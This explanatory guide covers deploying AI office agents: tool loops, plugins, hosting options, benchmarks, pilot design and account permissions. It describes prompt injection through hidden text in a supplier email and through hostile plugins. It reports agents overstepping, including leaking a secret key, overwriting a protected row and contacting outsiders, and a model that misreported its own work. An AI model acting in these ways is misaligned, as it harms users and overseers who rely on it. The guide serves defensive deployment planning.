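# Deploying AI agents across office software: plugins, permissions and oversight

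## What an office agent is and how it acts for someone

An office agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work in email, documents, spreadsheets, slides and business software by calling tools. If a user asks about late deliveries, a chatbot writes advice on how to chase them, while an office agent with access to the mailbox can find the delivery notices, enter the new dates in a spreadsheet and write to the colleagues waiting for the goods. Both may run on the same language model, but the agent has a program around the model that turns some of its output into actions in other software and keeps it running, step after step, until it finishes or somebody stops it.

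The current products developed from tools for programmers. Claude Cowork, the AI company Anthropic's office agent, shares its architecture with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, according to *Get started with Claude Cowork*. OpenAI built its coding agent, Codex, into ChatGPT Work, and reported in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) that more than 1 million people were already using Codex for work outside software development. Because of this origin, an office agent may well write a short program to deal with an awkward file, which may surprise office staff.

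One invented example will serve throughout. A distributor with 400 employees buys from a few dozen suppliers, who email new prices and delivery dates every month. A purchasing analyst copies these into a spreadsheet, makes slides about what has changed and emails the slides to 12 managers. The company wants an agent to do all of this. In *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI describes a similar agent that its own staff built. It pulls data every Friday, draws charts, writes a summary and shares the report with the team.

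### The working loop

The loop starts when the analyst types a request, "update the supplier sheet from last month's emails, make the usual slides and send them to the managers", or a schedule submits it automatically. The program sends the model this request with any standing instructions and a list of the tools it may use. The model then writes a plan: search the mailbox, open the attachments, compare the prices with last month's, update the sheet, build the slides, and send them.

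The agent then makes a tool call, which is a request to another program. A language model only produces text, so it can't open a mailbox itself. It writes a structured request, in effect "search mail, from these suppliers, received in September". The surrounding program checks whether the settings allow that call, may ask the analyst to approve it, and passes it to the mail service. The mail service returns, say, 43 messages. The program adds them to the model's input and runs the model again, and the model produces the next step based on the request, the plan and the 43 emails.

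The agent can change its plan at any turn. It may write a script to extract the figures from a price list that a supplier sent as a scanned image, or search again under a different name if another supplier's email is missing. Anthropic says Cowork splits complicated jobs into subtasks and can run several sub-agents (helper agents that each do part of the work) in parallel, while the employee watches the progress and can redirect the work midway.

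Mistakes in this loop carry over from one step to the next. If the agent misreads a price per pallet as a price per unit in the third step, the wrong figure is in the spreadsheet by the tenth and on a manager's slide by the twentieth, and every later step may look normal. The loop also puts the supplier's and the analyst's words into the same stream of text, so the model has to work out which are instructions, and it can get this wrong.

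Offices have automated work for decades with tools such as mail rules and spreadsheet macros, which follow steps that someone fixed beforehand. A mail rule moves every message from a given sender into a folder, and a macro copies cell C4 into a summary. If a supplier inserts a column, the macro halts or copies the wrong cell, and it will do the same next month. An agent can read the column headings and will probably still copy the right cell, but nobody can read its steps in advance, and it may take different steps on two runs over the same inbox. Its owner therefore learns less from one good run than a macro's owner learns from one careful test on a typical file. Because an organisation can't write out an agent's steps beforehand, it has to set limits on what the agent may do.

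The two kinds mix in practice, with a fixed trigger starting the run and the agent deciding everything after that. The trigger can be an ordinary timer or another system. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that a support tool or internal workflow can start a workspace agent through a programming interface.

### What connectors, skills, hooks and plugins add

A connector lets an agent use an outside service such as a mailbox or file store. OpenAI calls it an app. Each connector adds to the tool calls the agent can make; a mail connector, for example, might add "search mail", "read message" and "send message". It also brings a sign-in to the service, and what the agent can reach depends heavily on whose account is used. The agent's own code need not have access to the sign-in credentials. In Cowork's cloud version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork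 architecture overview*, the authorisation tokens for connectors never enter the environment where the agent's code runs, and Anthropic's servers make the connector calls separately.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by outside programs, called MCP servers. Each server lists its tools, with a description of each and the inputs it expects. The model therefore relies on descriptions written by whoever wrote the server. As of November 2026, Anthropic's default for organisations exempts a read-only tool from per-task approval only if the connector labels it as read-only. Most custom connectors don't label their tools this way, so employees have to approve the read-only ones too.

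A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a kind of task. The model reads the instructions while it plans. The distributor's skill for the monthly report might explain that prices exclude freight, name the tabs of the spreadsheet and specify the slide template. Written instructions alone don't give the agent access to any new mailbox or folder, though the agent can run any scripts in the skill.

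A hook is a command in a plugin that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, such as just before each tool call. The distributor could use a hook to compare the recipients of an outgoing email with the list of 12 managers and block the message if they differ. Hooks are rule-based automation inside the agent's loop. They run whether or not the model would have chosen to run them, which makes them useful for checks like this one but also makes a malicious hook worrying.

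A plugin is an installable bundle of skills, connectors, hooks or helper agents, though vendors use the word loosely. Anthropic's announcement, *Cowork and plugins for teams across the enterprise* (2026), described plugins as combining skills, commands and connectors, while the company's current help pages list skills, connectors and sub-agents. OpenAI introduced plugins in July 2026 mainly as a way to connect ChatGPT to other software, but by September its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* described them as reusable instructions combined with connected apps. OpenAI is now moving customers to plugins from custom GPTs, its older made-to-order chatbots. Affected Enterprise workspaces have been unable to create new custom GPTs since 26 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to retire most existing ones on 11 December. Under either vendor's definition, installing one plugin can change both the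 instructions an agent follows and the systems it reaches, which is why organisations distribute plugins through catalogues they control.

### The main products in late 2026

Anthropic offers Claude Cowork on all its paid plans, for desktop, web and mobile. Users describe the outcome they want, and Cowork produces the finished files. It is on by default for organisations, except those that have enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Anthropic is also merging Cowork with its ordinary chat so that any conversation can become a task, but organisations on Team and Enterprise plans keep the two separate unless they opt in.

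Microsoft's nearest equivalent is Copilot Cowork, which left preview on 16 June 2026 (*Copilot Cowork is now generally available*, 2026). When Microsoft first showed it, Campus Technology's *Microsoft Intros 'Cowork' Feature for Copilot, AI Updates* (2026) reported that it takes a goal, makes a structured plan and carries it out in the background with context from Outlook, Teams, Excel, files and meetings. Microsoft sells a separate product, Agent 365, for overseeing its own and other companies' agents. It includes a registry of an organisation's agents and controls over which users, data and tools each agent may work with.

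OpenAI has two products that are easy to confuse. Workspace agents, launched in April 2026, are shared. A team builds one for a repeatable job, and anyone with permission can run it in ChatGPT or the messaging service Slack. ChatGPT Work, launched in July, is an agent that an individual employee directs. The distinction became less clear on 29 September, when OpenAI added team tasks, which are recurring jobs that several colleagues maintain together.

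Google's counterpart is Workspace Intelligence, released in April 2026 to link Gmail, Docs, Sheets, Drive and Chat to agents that run on its Gemini models. This description comes from *OpenAI ships workspace agents to let teams build shared AI assistants*, an article on the news site NeuronFeed, and deserves less weight than a vendor's own documentation.

### Where the work runs

An agent can work in the vendor's cloud, on the employee's computer with an isolated virtual machine for code, or in the employee's browser. Cowork is the best example because Anthropic offers all three options and documents them in detail.

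In the cloud version, the whole loop runs on Anthropic's servers. Each session gets its own sandbox, an isolated environment that is destroyed when the session ends. The sandbox can't reach private addresses on the customer's network, and its outgoing traffic passes through a proxy that allows only approved destinations. If the task needs a file on the analyst's laptop, the request goes through the Claude Desktop app, which must be open on that laptop and can reach only the folders she has connected. Anthropic states that its servers then process the file's contents. Copilot Cowork and OpenAI's workspace agents also run in their vendors' clouds. Running in the cloud suits a monthly job because the run doesn't depend on anyone's laptop being awake.

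The local version of Cowork uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one, to run only shell commands and the code that Claude writes. The agent's loop, the reading and writing of files, the fetching of web pages and any MCP servers that a plugin installs locally all run directly on the employee's computer, behind a permission system in the application. Anthropic notes that Cowork continues to work with its file and web tools if the virtual machine fails to start. The virtual machine protects the computer from the agent's code but does little to protect the employee's files from the agent. Local running is also being phased out. In Anthropic's merged version of chat and Cowork, tasks run in the cloud, and *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* gives no option to run them locally.

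The agent uses a browser for websites with no connector, such as a supplier's ordering portal, where it reads the page, clicks and types. With the Claude in Chrome extension, it works in the employee's own browser, on accounts she has already signed in to. The Claude desktop app also has a separate browser, which has none of her logins until she signs in there or imports them. Importing is on by default for organisations, and Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* warns that anything she signs in to there stays available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT uses a remote browser for public websites when a connected app can't complete the task, according to *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

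What an organisation can see and control differs between these places. Three tools come up repeatedly. Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of sessions. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for streaming events, such as tool calls and approval decisions, to a company's monitoring software. Endpoint detection is security software that monitors activity on employees' computers. The entries below combine information from several of Anthropic's administrator guides for Team and Enterprise plans, as of autumn 2026.

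| Where Cowork runs | What the organisation can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cloud | Sessions through the Compliance API; events through OpenTelemetry. Endpoint detection sees nothing. | Cloud sessions on or off (default: on for Team, off for Enterprise); network destinations; whether employees must approve each gated call afresh |
| Employee's computer, with code in a virtual machine | Events through OpenTelemetry; on Enterprise plans, session content through the Compliance API. Endpoint detection inside the virtual machine is in beta on macOS and Windows. | Local MCP servers and desktop extensions on or off for managed devices; network destinations. Administrators can't centrally delete the history on the computer. |
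| Employee's browser | Web traffic leaves from the employee's machine, so to the website it looks like traffic from her device. | Each browser on or off; one list of allowed and blocked sites for both; import of logins on or off |

Anthropic states that the network setting doesn't apply to Claude's web search and web fetch tools, to MCP connections or to Claude in Chrome. An agent may therefore still be able to read web pages and send email when an administrator allows no network destinations.

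Such tables also go out of date quickly. In June 2026, the *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* told administrators that Anthropic's audit logs and Compliance API recorded no Cowork activity. By autumn, the Compliance API was recording it. A company that rejected Cowork in June because its activity wasn't recorded would have had to reconsider within months, and one that approved it because of a particular setting should check that the setting still works the same way.

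### Three sources of harm

Harm from an office agent can start with the agent itself, with content that reaches it from outside, or with a plugin. Distinguishing these sources is useful because they require different precautions. For example, vetting plugins doesn't prevent the agent from misreading a price.

The agent may make a mistake, as with the pallet price above. It may also overreach by doing something the user never asked for, with no attacker involved. Suppose one supplier's price list is missing. To complete the report, the distributor's agent writes to the supplier from the analyst's address to ask for it, and mentions what a competitor charges. Every step served the task, but the company has leaked a confidential price. Cowork has a mode in which an automated check replaces most approval prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that this check can miss risky actions. Anthropic advises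 users to closely monitor work that involves money, important files or messages sent in their name, all of which are part of the distributor's job.

Outside content can also misdirect the agent. In a prompt injection, the agent treats text in an email, file or web page as an instruction, even though its user never gave it. A supplier's message might contain a line in white type on a white background that tells the agent to send the full price comparison to an unfamiliar address. The analyst wouldn't see the line, but the agent would read it. The supplier may not be responsible, because someone else could have broken into its mailbox and sent the message. Anthropic says its browser safeguards reduce the risk of such attacks but can't eliminate it. The distributor can't keep strangers' text away from its agent either, because the agent's job is to read email from other companies.

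Lastly, the plugin may be faulty or hostile. A faulty plugin might contain a skill that treats every price as being in dollars, which would make the report wrong each month. A hostile one might make excellent slides but also send a copy of the spreadsheet to its maker. In a local Cowork session, a plugin's MCP server runs on the employee's computer, outside the virtual machine that isolates the agent's code. A plugin can also contain hostile text. An attacker who sends an email has to trick the agent into treating the text as an instruction, but the author of a skill doesn't, because the agent is supposed to follow its skills.

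## Choosing which work to hand to an agent

Before changing any settings, a company can limit all three sources of harm by choosing what the agent works on. It should decide on each step of a job separately, because a job usually mixes safe and risky actions. Preparing the monthly supplier report involves reading price lists, which changes nothing, and sending email, which nobody can take back. The analyst starts by writing out the job as she does it now, including steps that come up only in bad months, such as chasing a supplier who hasn't sent a list. She then asks four questions about each step.

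### The four questions

1. Can somebody undo the action? She can restore last month's spreadsheet if the company keeps earlier versions, but she can't unsend an email. There is also a time limit, since restoring the sheet on Tuesday doesn't cancel an order that a manager placed on Monday.
2. Does it reach people outside the company? Emails can, and so can calendar invitations, shared links and entries in a supplier's ordering portal.
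3. How sensitive is the data? Each supplier already knows its own prices, but a competitor would pay for the sheet that sets all of them side by side. The question is about everything the agent has in front of it at that step.
4. Can a person check the result faster than do the work? If not, the agent saves little, however safe the step is.

An employee should take any irreversible action that reaches outsiders, though the agent may write the draft. If the data is sensitive, the company should ask whether the agent needs it for that step. For the distributor, the answers might look like this.

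| Step | Can someone undo it? | Does it reach outsiders? | Sensitive data? | Faster to check than to do? | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the suppliers' emails and open the attachments | Nothing to undo | No | Yes | Yes, with a list of the suppliers who should have written | Agent |
| Enter prices and dates in the sheet | Yes, from an earlier version | No | Yes | Yes, with the attachments open alongside | Agent, then the analyst checks |
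| Work out what has changed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | A spreadsheet formula |
| Make the slides | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Agent, then the analyst checks |
| Email the slides to 12 managers | No | No | Yes | Yes, in seconds | Agent drafts, analyst sends |
| Ask a supplier for a missing price list | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent has seen other suppliers' prices | No, the email takes a minute to write | Analyst |

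Subtracting last month's price from this month's is the same calculation every time, so a formula does it more reliably than an agent. The email to the managers is a borderline case. The company might later let the agent send it, because correcting a mistake in front of 12 colleagues is embarrassing but usually easy. Deciding which supplier to drop isn't in the table, and the analyst should probably keep that decision, because checking the agent's recommendation would require her to repeat most of the comparison.

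### How often agents finish office work

The fourth question depends on how often the result is right. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts, bank records and a company's written policy. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The agents worked from screenshots, and the researchers scored the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did much worse on longer tasks, finishing 20–24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

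In September, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave a much higher figure for that model, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. This is a partial score, the average share of credit earned per task, so an agent could score 73% without fully completing any task. The closest June comparison is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, but OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, which *RSIAgent* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, counts as 82 of the 108. Agents have probably improved a good deal since June, but the announcement doesn't give the share of tasks that Astra fully completes.

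OSWorld 2.0 also includes video editing and engineering drawings, which the distributor doesn't need. Newer tests are closer to its work. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) gave agents 70 questions about complete spreadsheet files. Professionals wrote the questions as they would ask a colleague. An answer passed only if it met every criterion, about 11 on average. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 38.3% of attempts, and the median among 20 model configurations was 19.3%. These scores probably understate performance on ordinary requests, because the professionals started from work in which AI models had already failed them. But the agents only had to answer in text, so the test didn't cover damage to the spreadsheet.

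GDP.xlsx describes a model that was asked to list tenancies from a rent workbook and left out three that qualified only because of break clauses on a separate tab. Every row in such a list can be correct even though the list is incomplete. If the distributor's agent misses a supplier, the analyst won't notice by comparing each row with its email. She has to compare the sheet with a list of the suppliers she expects.

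Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoCowork*, scored the files that agents produced in 240 slide, document, spreadsheet and mixed tasks. The best configuration scored 42.25 out of 100 overall and 30.62 on the mixed tasks, where several files have to agree, as the distributor's sheet and slides do. These are average credits again. Liu and colleagues tested only two models on the full set, neither among the strongest available. Their most useful result for a buyer is that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 scored 46.76 on spreadsheets in Claude Code but 15.76 in another program, OpenCode. A company should therefore test the product it means to buy, because a model's good score in another program may not carry over.

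The highest full-pass rates come from *EverydayBench* (2026), where a task passes if it scores at least 85% overall and meets a minimum score on every component. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 54.55% of tasks, while the pass rate across all 1,771 runs was 32.30%. No system passed more than 48% of the comparison tasks, but the best system passed 76.92% of the tasks that asked for a custom-made product. If the distributor's agent has the same strengths, it will be better at making the slides than at comparing the prices on them, and good-looking slides may make the analyst less suspicious of the numbers.

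### From one step to a whole run

A long job can fail often even when each step rarely does. If a run has 30 independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds about 74% of the time (0.99^30). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 97% of the time. For the whole run to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.97% of the time.

The steps are probably not independent. One scanned price list that the agent can't read may spoil four steps in the same run, so failures cluster and more runs finish without errors than the 74% figure implies. But the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* tended to lose details they had gathered early in a long task, which makes later steps less reliable and error-free runs less common. An agent could also notice an error and repair it, but the models spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair. In one purchase-order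 task, new chat messages changed the budget and the permitted vendors while the agent was working, and the agents often failed to revise decisions they had already made.

Failures can also repeat from month to month, as the misread pallet price would if the supplier always quotes that way. The multiplication shows how quickly reliability falls as a task gets longer, but it won't predict the distributor's failure rate.

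It is easy to mistake the success rate of an agent's tool calls for the success rate of its tasks. An activity log typically shows whether each call went through, but not whether it was the right call. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a test by Microsoft researchers, gave agents 206 email and calendar tasks. The best agent, which used the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5, made 1,170 tool calls, and 99.7% of them ran without a technical failure. At under six calls per task, it should have passed about 98% of tasks if technical failures were the only problem, but it passed 33.5%. Some tasks needed tools that the agents lacked, though this doesn't seem to explain the gap. When the researchers excluded tasks with access problems, Sonnet 4.5 passed only 28.3% of the rest, although these were a different mix of tasks. The researchers also ran each model only once.

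### Actions nobody asked for

Benchmarks that check only the finished work can miss overreach, because an agent may overstep and still complete the job. Some tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* included a separate check for side effects. One agent published a software project as instructed but leaked a secret access key in one of the project's files. When another encountered an unexpected prompt, it repeatedly shut down the office program LibreOffice and ignored warnings about recovering documents.

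The researchers also reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of the tasks the agents bypassed the interface meant for users, and in about 14% they extracted data hidden inside an application. Bypassing the interface can be faster and isn't always harmful, but in the purchase-order task GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

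Developers run safety tests before a release. On an internal computer-use safety benchmark, where lower is better, OpenAI reported 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 22.0% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI picked tasks to provoke misbehaviour and switched off protections that its products normally have, so an office shouldn't expect these rates in everyday work. With an automatic reviewer checking the agent's actions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. The ranking deserves some caution because OpenAI designed and ran the test and sells the model that scored best.

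OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved it after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done. All three articles relay the Journal's report, and none states how often any of this happened.

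According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", but a model that keeps working despite obstacles may also exceed the limits set for it. If a price list is missing, for example, the analyst may prefer that the agent leave a gap in the sheet and add a note rather than email the supplier.

The decision also affects how the analyst checks the work. She should inspect the spreadsheet and the sent-mail folder directly, since an agent's summary of its own run may be wrong. The company also can't assume that an updated version will stay within limits as well as the one it tested.

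### What a run saves

Suppose a run replaces 60 minutes of the analyst's work, and she spends 10 minutes checking it. In 8% of runs she finds a failure that takes her 90 minutes to fix, perhaps 60 to do the job by hand and 30 to clear up. The average saving per run is 60 − 10 − (0.08 × 90) = 42.8 minutes.

Suppose that a further 2% of runs fail and she doesn't notice. The saving of 42.8 minutes per run disappears if each of these failures does as much harm as losing 2,140 minutes of work (42.8 ÷ 0.02), or about 36 hours. A misspelt slide title does far less harm than that, but a wrong price that leads a manager to sign a year's contract with the wrong supplier could easily do more.

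These numbers are invented, but they help with decisions such as how long to spend on checking. If the analyst cut her check from 10 minutes to 2, she would save 8 minutes per run. If the shorter check let unseen failures rise from 2% to 4%, it would save time overall only if each unseen failure wasted less than 400 minutes, or just under seven hours. The shorter check therefore seems a bad choice for price data.

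The saving also depends on the assumed 8% failure rate. With these costs, visible failures alone eliminate the saving once they reach 56% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon failed 61.7% of its attempts in GDP.xlsx, and at that rate the analyst would lose about five and a half minutes per run. The comparison is slightly too harsh, since an answer that misses one criterion may need two minutes of correction rather than 90. Still, a company that assumes an 8% failure rate without measuring it is taking a large risk.

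How often the job recurs also matters. A monthly job that saves 42.8 minutes each time saves under nine hours a year. If setting up and testing the agent takes two working days, the company needs almost two years to recover that time, so it might do better to start with a similar weekly or daily job. The company also has to pay for the model. The best run in OSWorld 2.0 cost roughly $72 per task, which could be more than the analyst's time is worth.

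### Testing the choice in a pilot

Many companies have gone ahead without clear evidence of a financial return. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people for McKinsey in May and June. Of the respondents at organisations with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share stayed at 22% at smaller organisations, which probably include the distributor. Only 37% of respondents attributed any effect on their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and tax) to AI, about the same as the year before.

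Yet 80% said that AI had improved their own productivity. Both answers could be accurate, because an analyst who saves 40 minutes doesn't raise profit unless she uses that time for something valuable. People may also overestimate how much time they save, particularly if they forget to count the time spent checking. The survey covers AI of every kind and relies on what respondents believe, so it can't show whether office agents are worth the money. It does suggest that a pilot needs a comparison group, because asking the analyst whether she feels faster isn't enough.

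The distributor could begin by giving the agent copies of last year's supplier emails, but no ability to send anything, and comparing the resulting sheets with those the analyst made at the time. Where they differ, someone checks the original email, since the analyst will have made mistakes too. The sample should include awkward cases, such as a supplier that changed its column order or sent a correction two days later.

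A live trial comes next. If there are 40 suppliers, the company randomly assigns 20 to the agent each month, and the analyst handles the other 20 by hand. A busy month then affects both groups. A colleague checks a sample of rows from each group against the emails, without knowing which method produced them. The analyst records all the time she spends on the agent's half, including writing instructions, checking and correcting. Until the trial ends, she sends every email herself and saves a copy of the sheet before each run in case the agent damages it.

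Detecting rare failures takes more data than a short trial provides. If 2% of runs fail without anyone noticing, a trial of 30 runs will contain no such failure more than half the time. It takes about 150 clean runs to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, which would take more than 12 years for a monthly job. Counting each price list separately gives a larger sample, because a year of old emails from 40 suppliers contains 480 lists. But 12 lists in the same layout from one supplier provide less evidence than 12 from different suppliers, because the agent will tend to get all the lists in one layout right or all of them wrong.

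Before the live trial starts, the company should write down when it will stop and who can make that decision. Reasonable conditions for the distributor would be:

- Stop at once if the agent contacts anyone outside the company, or changes a file that isn't part of the job.
- Stop at once if the agent's account of a run doesn't match the sheet or the sent-mail folder.
- Pause if the agent's rows contain more errors than the analyst's in two months running.
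- End the trial if checking and correcting take longer than doing the work by hand in two months out of three.
- Run the old emails again and restart the count if the vendor changes the model.

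## Whose account and authority the agent uses

Before even a pilot can begin, the distributor must give the agent access to a mailbox and a file store. Those services check an account before they return anything, so the distributor must choose whose account the agent will use. That choice determines which files the agent can reach, whose name appears in the services' records, and what happens to the monthly report if the analyst resigns.

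### How an employee grants access

Connectors commonly use OAuth, a standard that lets one program use an account on another service without learning the password. MCP requires a newer version, OAuth 2.1, as Ibrahim and Li note in *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a paper on how to authorise agents. If the analyst connects her mailbox, the usual steps are these:

1. She clicks "Connect" in the agent product. The product sends her browser to the mail provider's own sign-in page, with a list of the permissions it wants.
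2. She signs in there as she normally would. The agent product never receives her password.
3. The provider shows her the permissions, such as "read your mail" or "send mail as you". Each permission is a scope. She accepts them, unless an administrator has already done so for the whole company.
4. The provider issues an access token to the agent product. A token is a string of characters that works like a visitor's badge. It stands for the analyst's account, the scopes she accepted and an expiry time.
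5. The product attaches the token to each tool call. The mail service checks that the token is genuine and hasn't expired, that its scopes cover the action, and that the analyst's account may open the message.
6. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The provider usually issues a refresh token as well, which the product exchanges for new access tokens without asking her to sign in again.

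The refresh token lets a scheduled report run while the analyst is asleep. It also means access she gave for an afternoon's experiment may still work months later.

Scopes tend to be broad. "Read your mail" normally covers the whole mailbox, including her emails to HR, though the report needs only the suppliers' messages. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents stay the same after the provider issues it, even if the task or the circumstances change.

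The consent employees give to the provider and the agent product's own settings are separate checks. According to OpenAI, changing ChatGPT's policy on future actions does not withdraw consent that employees have already given. To be certain that the agent can no longer access a mailbox, somebody has to withdraw that consent at the mail provider.

### Three ways to connect an agent

The analyst in these steps gave the agent delegated access, so it acts with the rights of the employee who asked. The company could instead use a shared connection, in which everyone who uses the agent works through one account, or give the agent its own account, called an agent identity.

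| | Delegated access | Shared connection | Agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can reach | What the employee can reach, within the scopes | What the connected account can reach, within the scopes, whoever asks | What administrators granted to the agent, or the employee's rights when it acts for her |
| Name in the connected service's records | The employee's, sometimes with the agent's | The connected account's | The agent's, sometimes with the employee's |
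| When the employee leaves | Access ends once the company disables her account and any remaining tokens expire | No change, unless the connected account was hers | The agent keeps working, but somebody else must take charge of it |

Delegated access lets a company reuse the permissions it has already set for its staff. OpenAI says, for instance, that ChatGPT's connection to Microsoft Teams can open only chats and channels that the user's Microsoft account can open. But the agent also inherits access the user should no longer have, such as access to a folder from her previous job. And an email the agent sends from her account may look the same in the mail service's records as one she wrote.

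OpenAI advises companies to remove departing employees' access promptly. SCIM, a standard for passing staff changes from a company's directory to its other software, can automate this. The company should disable the analyst's mail account as well as her ChatGPT account, because the mail provider may still have her consent on record.

Her monthly report will then stop until a colleague sets it up again. For scheduled tasks that use Slack, OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* explains that sharing a task doesn't transfer the original connection, so the colleague can create a copy that uses their own Slack account. Setting up the report again takes some work, but people soon notice when it's missing.

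### Shared connections in ChatGPT

A shared connection avoids the interruption, and colleagues don't have to connect their own accounts. The builder of a ChatGPT workspace agent chooses for each app between an "end-user account", which is delegated access, and an "agent-owned account", which is a shared connection. With an agent-owned account, the builder signs in to an account on the outside service, and everyone who runs the agent works through it.

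A single agent can use both a user's own account and a shared one. In OpenAI's *Building workspace agents in ChatGPT to complete repeatable, end-to-end work*, the example agent prepares salespeople for customer meetings. Each salesperson connects their own calendar and Gmail, but the agent reaches files in Microsoft SharePoint through a service account, which belongs to the sales team rather than to a person. Anyone who receives the agent can therefore reach all the SharePoint files open to that account. The builder allows many reading actions but blocks deletions and bulk changes.

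In Slack the builder doesn't have this choice. As of June 2026, OpenAI required every app connected to a Slack agent to use a shared connection. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack can't pause a run while each person who uses the agent signs in. OpenAI recommends a service account for these connections and warns that if a builder uses her personal account, colleagues may be able to read her data and act in her name. Administrators can limit which roles may publish agents with shared connections, and a cautious company would probably give that permission to only a few people.

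OpenAI extended the arrangement on 29 September 2026 with workspace connections. An administrator configures a connection to an approved tool, and a team owner turns it on for the team. Teammates can then run recurring tasks without connecting the service themselves. According to OpenAI's release notes, the connected account determines what information a task can access and what actions it can take. The same applies to @ChatGPT, an assistant that employees can mention in Slack and Microsoft Teams.

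With a shared connection, the file store typically records the service account as the user for every file the agent opens, no matter who made the request. To find out who made it, the company has to compare those entries with the agent product's own logs.

An agent that runs on a service account keeps working when the employee who built it leaves. If it runs on that employee's personal account, it stops working for the whole team once the company disables the account. If the company forgets to disable it, colleagues keep using the former employee's access rights through the agent.

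### Giving the agent its own identity

Microsoft Entra is a directory in which companies manage staff accounts and sign-ins, and Entra Agent ID adds identities for agents. Microsoft explains that a parent record called a blueprint creates each agent identity and obtains tokens for it. The identity has no password or other credentials of its own.

Such an agent can act on its own authority with no employee present, which suits background jobs. It can also have its own user account, for services that accept only users. The distributor might give the agent an account with a mailbox where suppliers send their price lists, so that it never has to open the analyst's mail.

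An agent can also act on behalf of an employee. She signs in to an application, which passes her token to the agent. The agent exchanges it for a token for the mail service and then, according to Microsoft, works with her permissions. The agent can't show her a consent screen, so an administrator has to approve the permissions beforehand. This last point comes from *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), an AI-written summary of a change to Microsoft's documentation, so administrators should check it against the original.

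Microsoft says administrators also can't give agents certain permissions, such as full control of all user accounts or the right to manage every application. Each agent can have a sponsor, an employee responsible for it. To prevent orphaned agents, Microsoft offers an automated workflow that can transfer the sponsorship if the sponsor changes roles or leaves. Without such a procedure, an agent identity could be worse than delegated access when somebody leaves, because the agent would keep running with nobody in charge of it.

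On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents from other vendors would automatically receive Entra identities once a company connects the vendor's platform to Agent 365. The vendors include Google, Salesforce, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. The feature is in preview, its capabilities vary by platform, and Microsoft expects to complete the rollout in December. A company can use these identities to tell agents from people in its directory, apply sign-in policies to the agents and revoke their access. The Anthropic product listed is Claude Managed Agents, not Claude Cowork, so a company that uses Cowork shouldn't assume that the announcement covers it.

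An Entra identity also doesn't necessarily replace the account each connector uses. If an agent on another platform reads files through a shared Google account, Google will presumably still check that account's rights. The company should find out which account each connector uses to access the outside service.

The blueprint holds the credentials for every agent created from it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises these credentials may affect all those agents. A company could limit the damage by using separate blueprints for agents that handle payroll and agents that format slides.

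### The overlap rule

When an agent works for an employee, it should be able to do only what she may do herself and what the company has granted to the agent:

effective rights = rights of the employee who asked ∩ rights granted to the agent

The symbol ∩ means whatever belongs to both sets. Suppose a junior analyst may open the Suppliers and Holidays folders, while the agent's grant covers Suppliers, Finance and Payroll. When she uses the agent, it should reach only Suppliers. Delegated access produces this result because the file store checks both her account and the scopes. Ibrahim and Li propose a similar rule but also require the agent to have an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to.

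A shared connection drops the employee's rights from the calculation:

effective rights = rights of the connected account ∩ rights granted to the agent

Suppose the finance manager set up the distributor's agent in a Slack channel and connected the file store with his own account, which can open all three of the granted folders. To estimate handling costs, the junior analyst asks the agent what the warehouse team costs per month. The agent searches the file store, finds the payroll file and posts it in the channel. The analyst did nothing wrong, and the agent answered her question. The file store let the agent open the file because the finance manager's account has access to it, and it received no information about who was asking.

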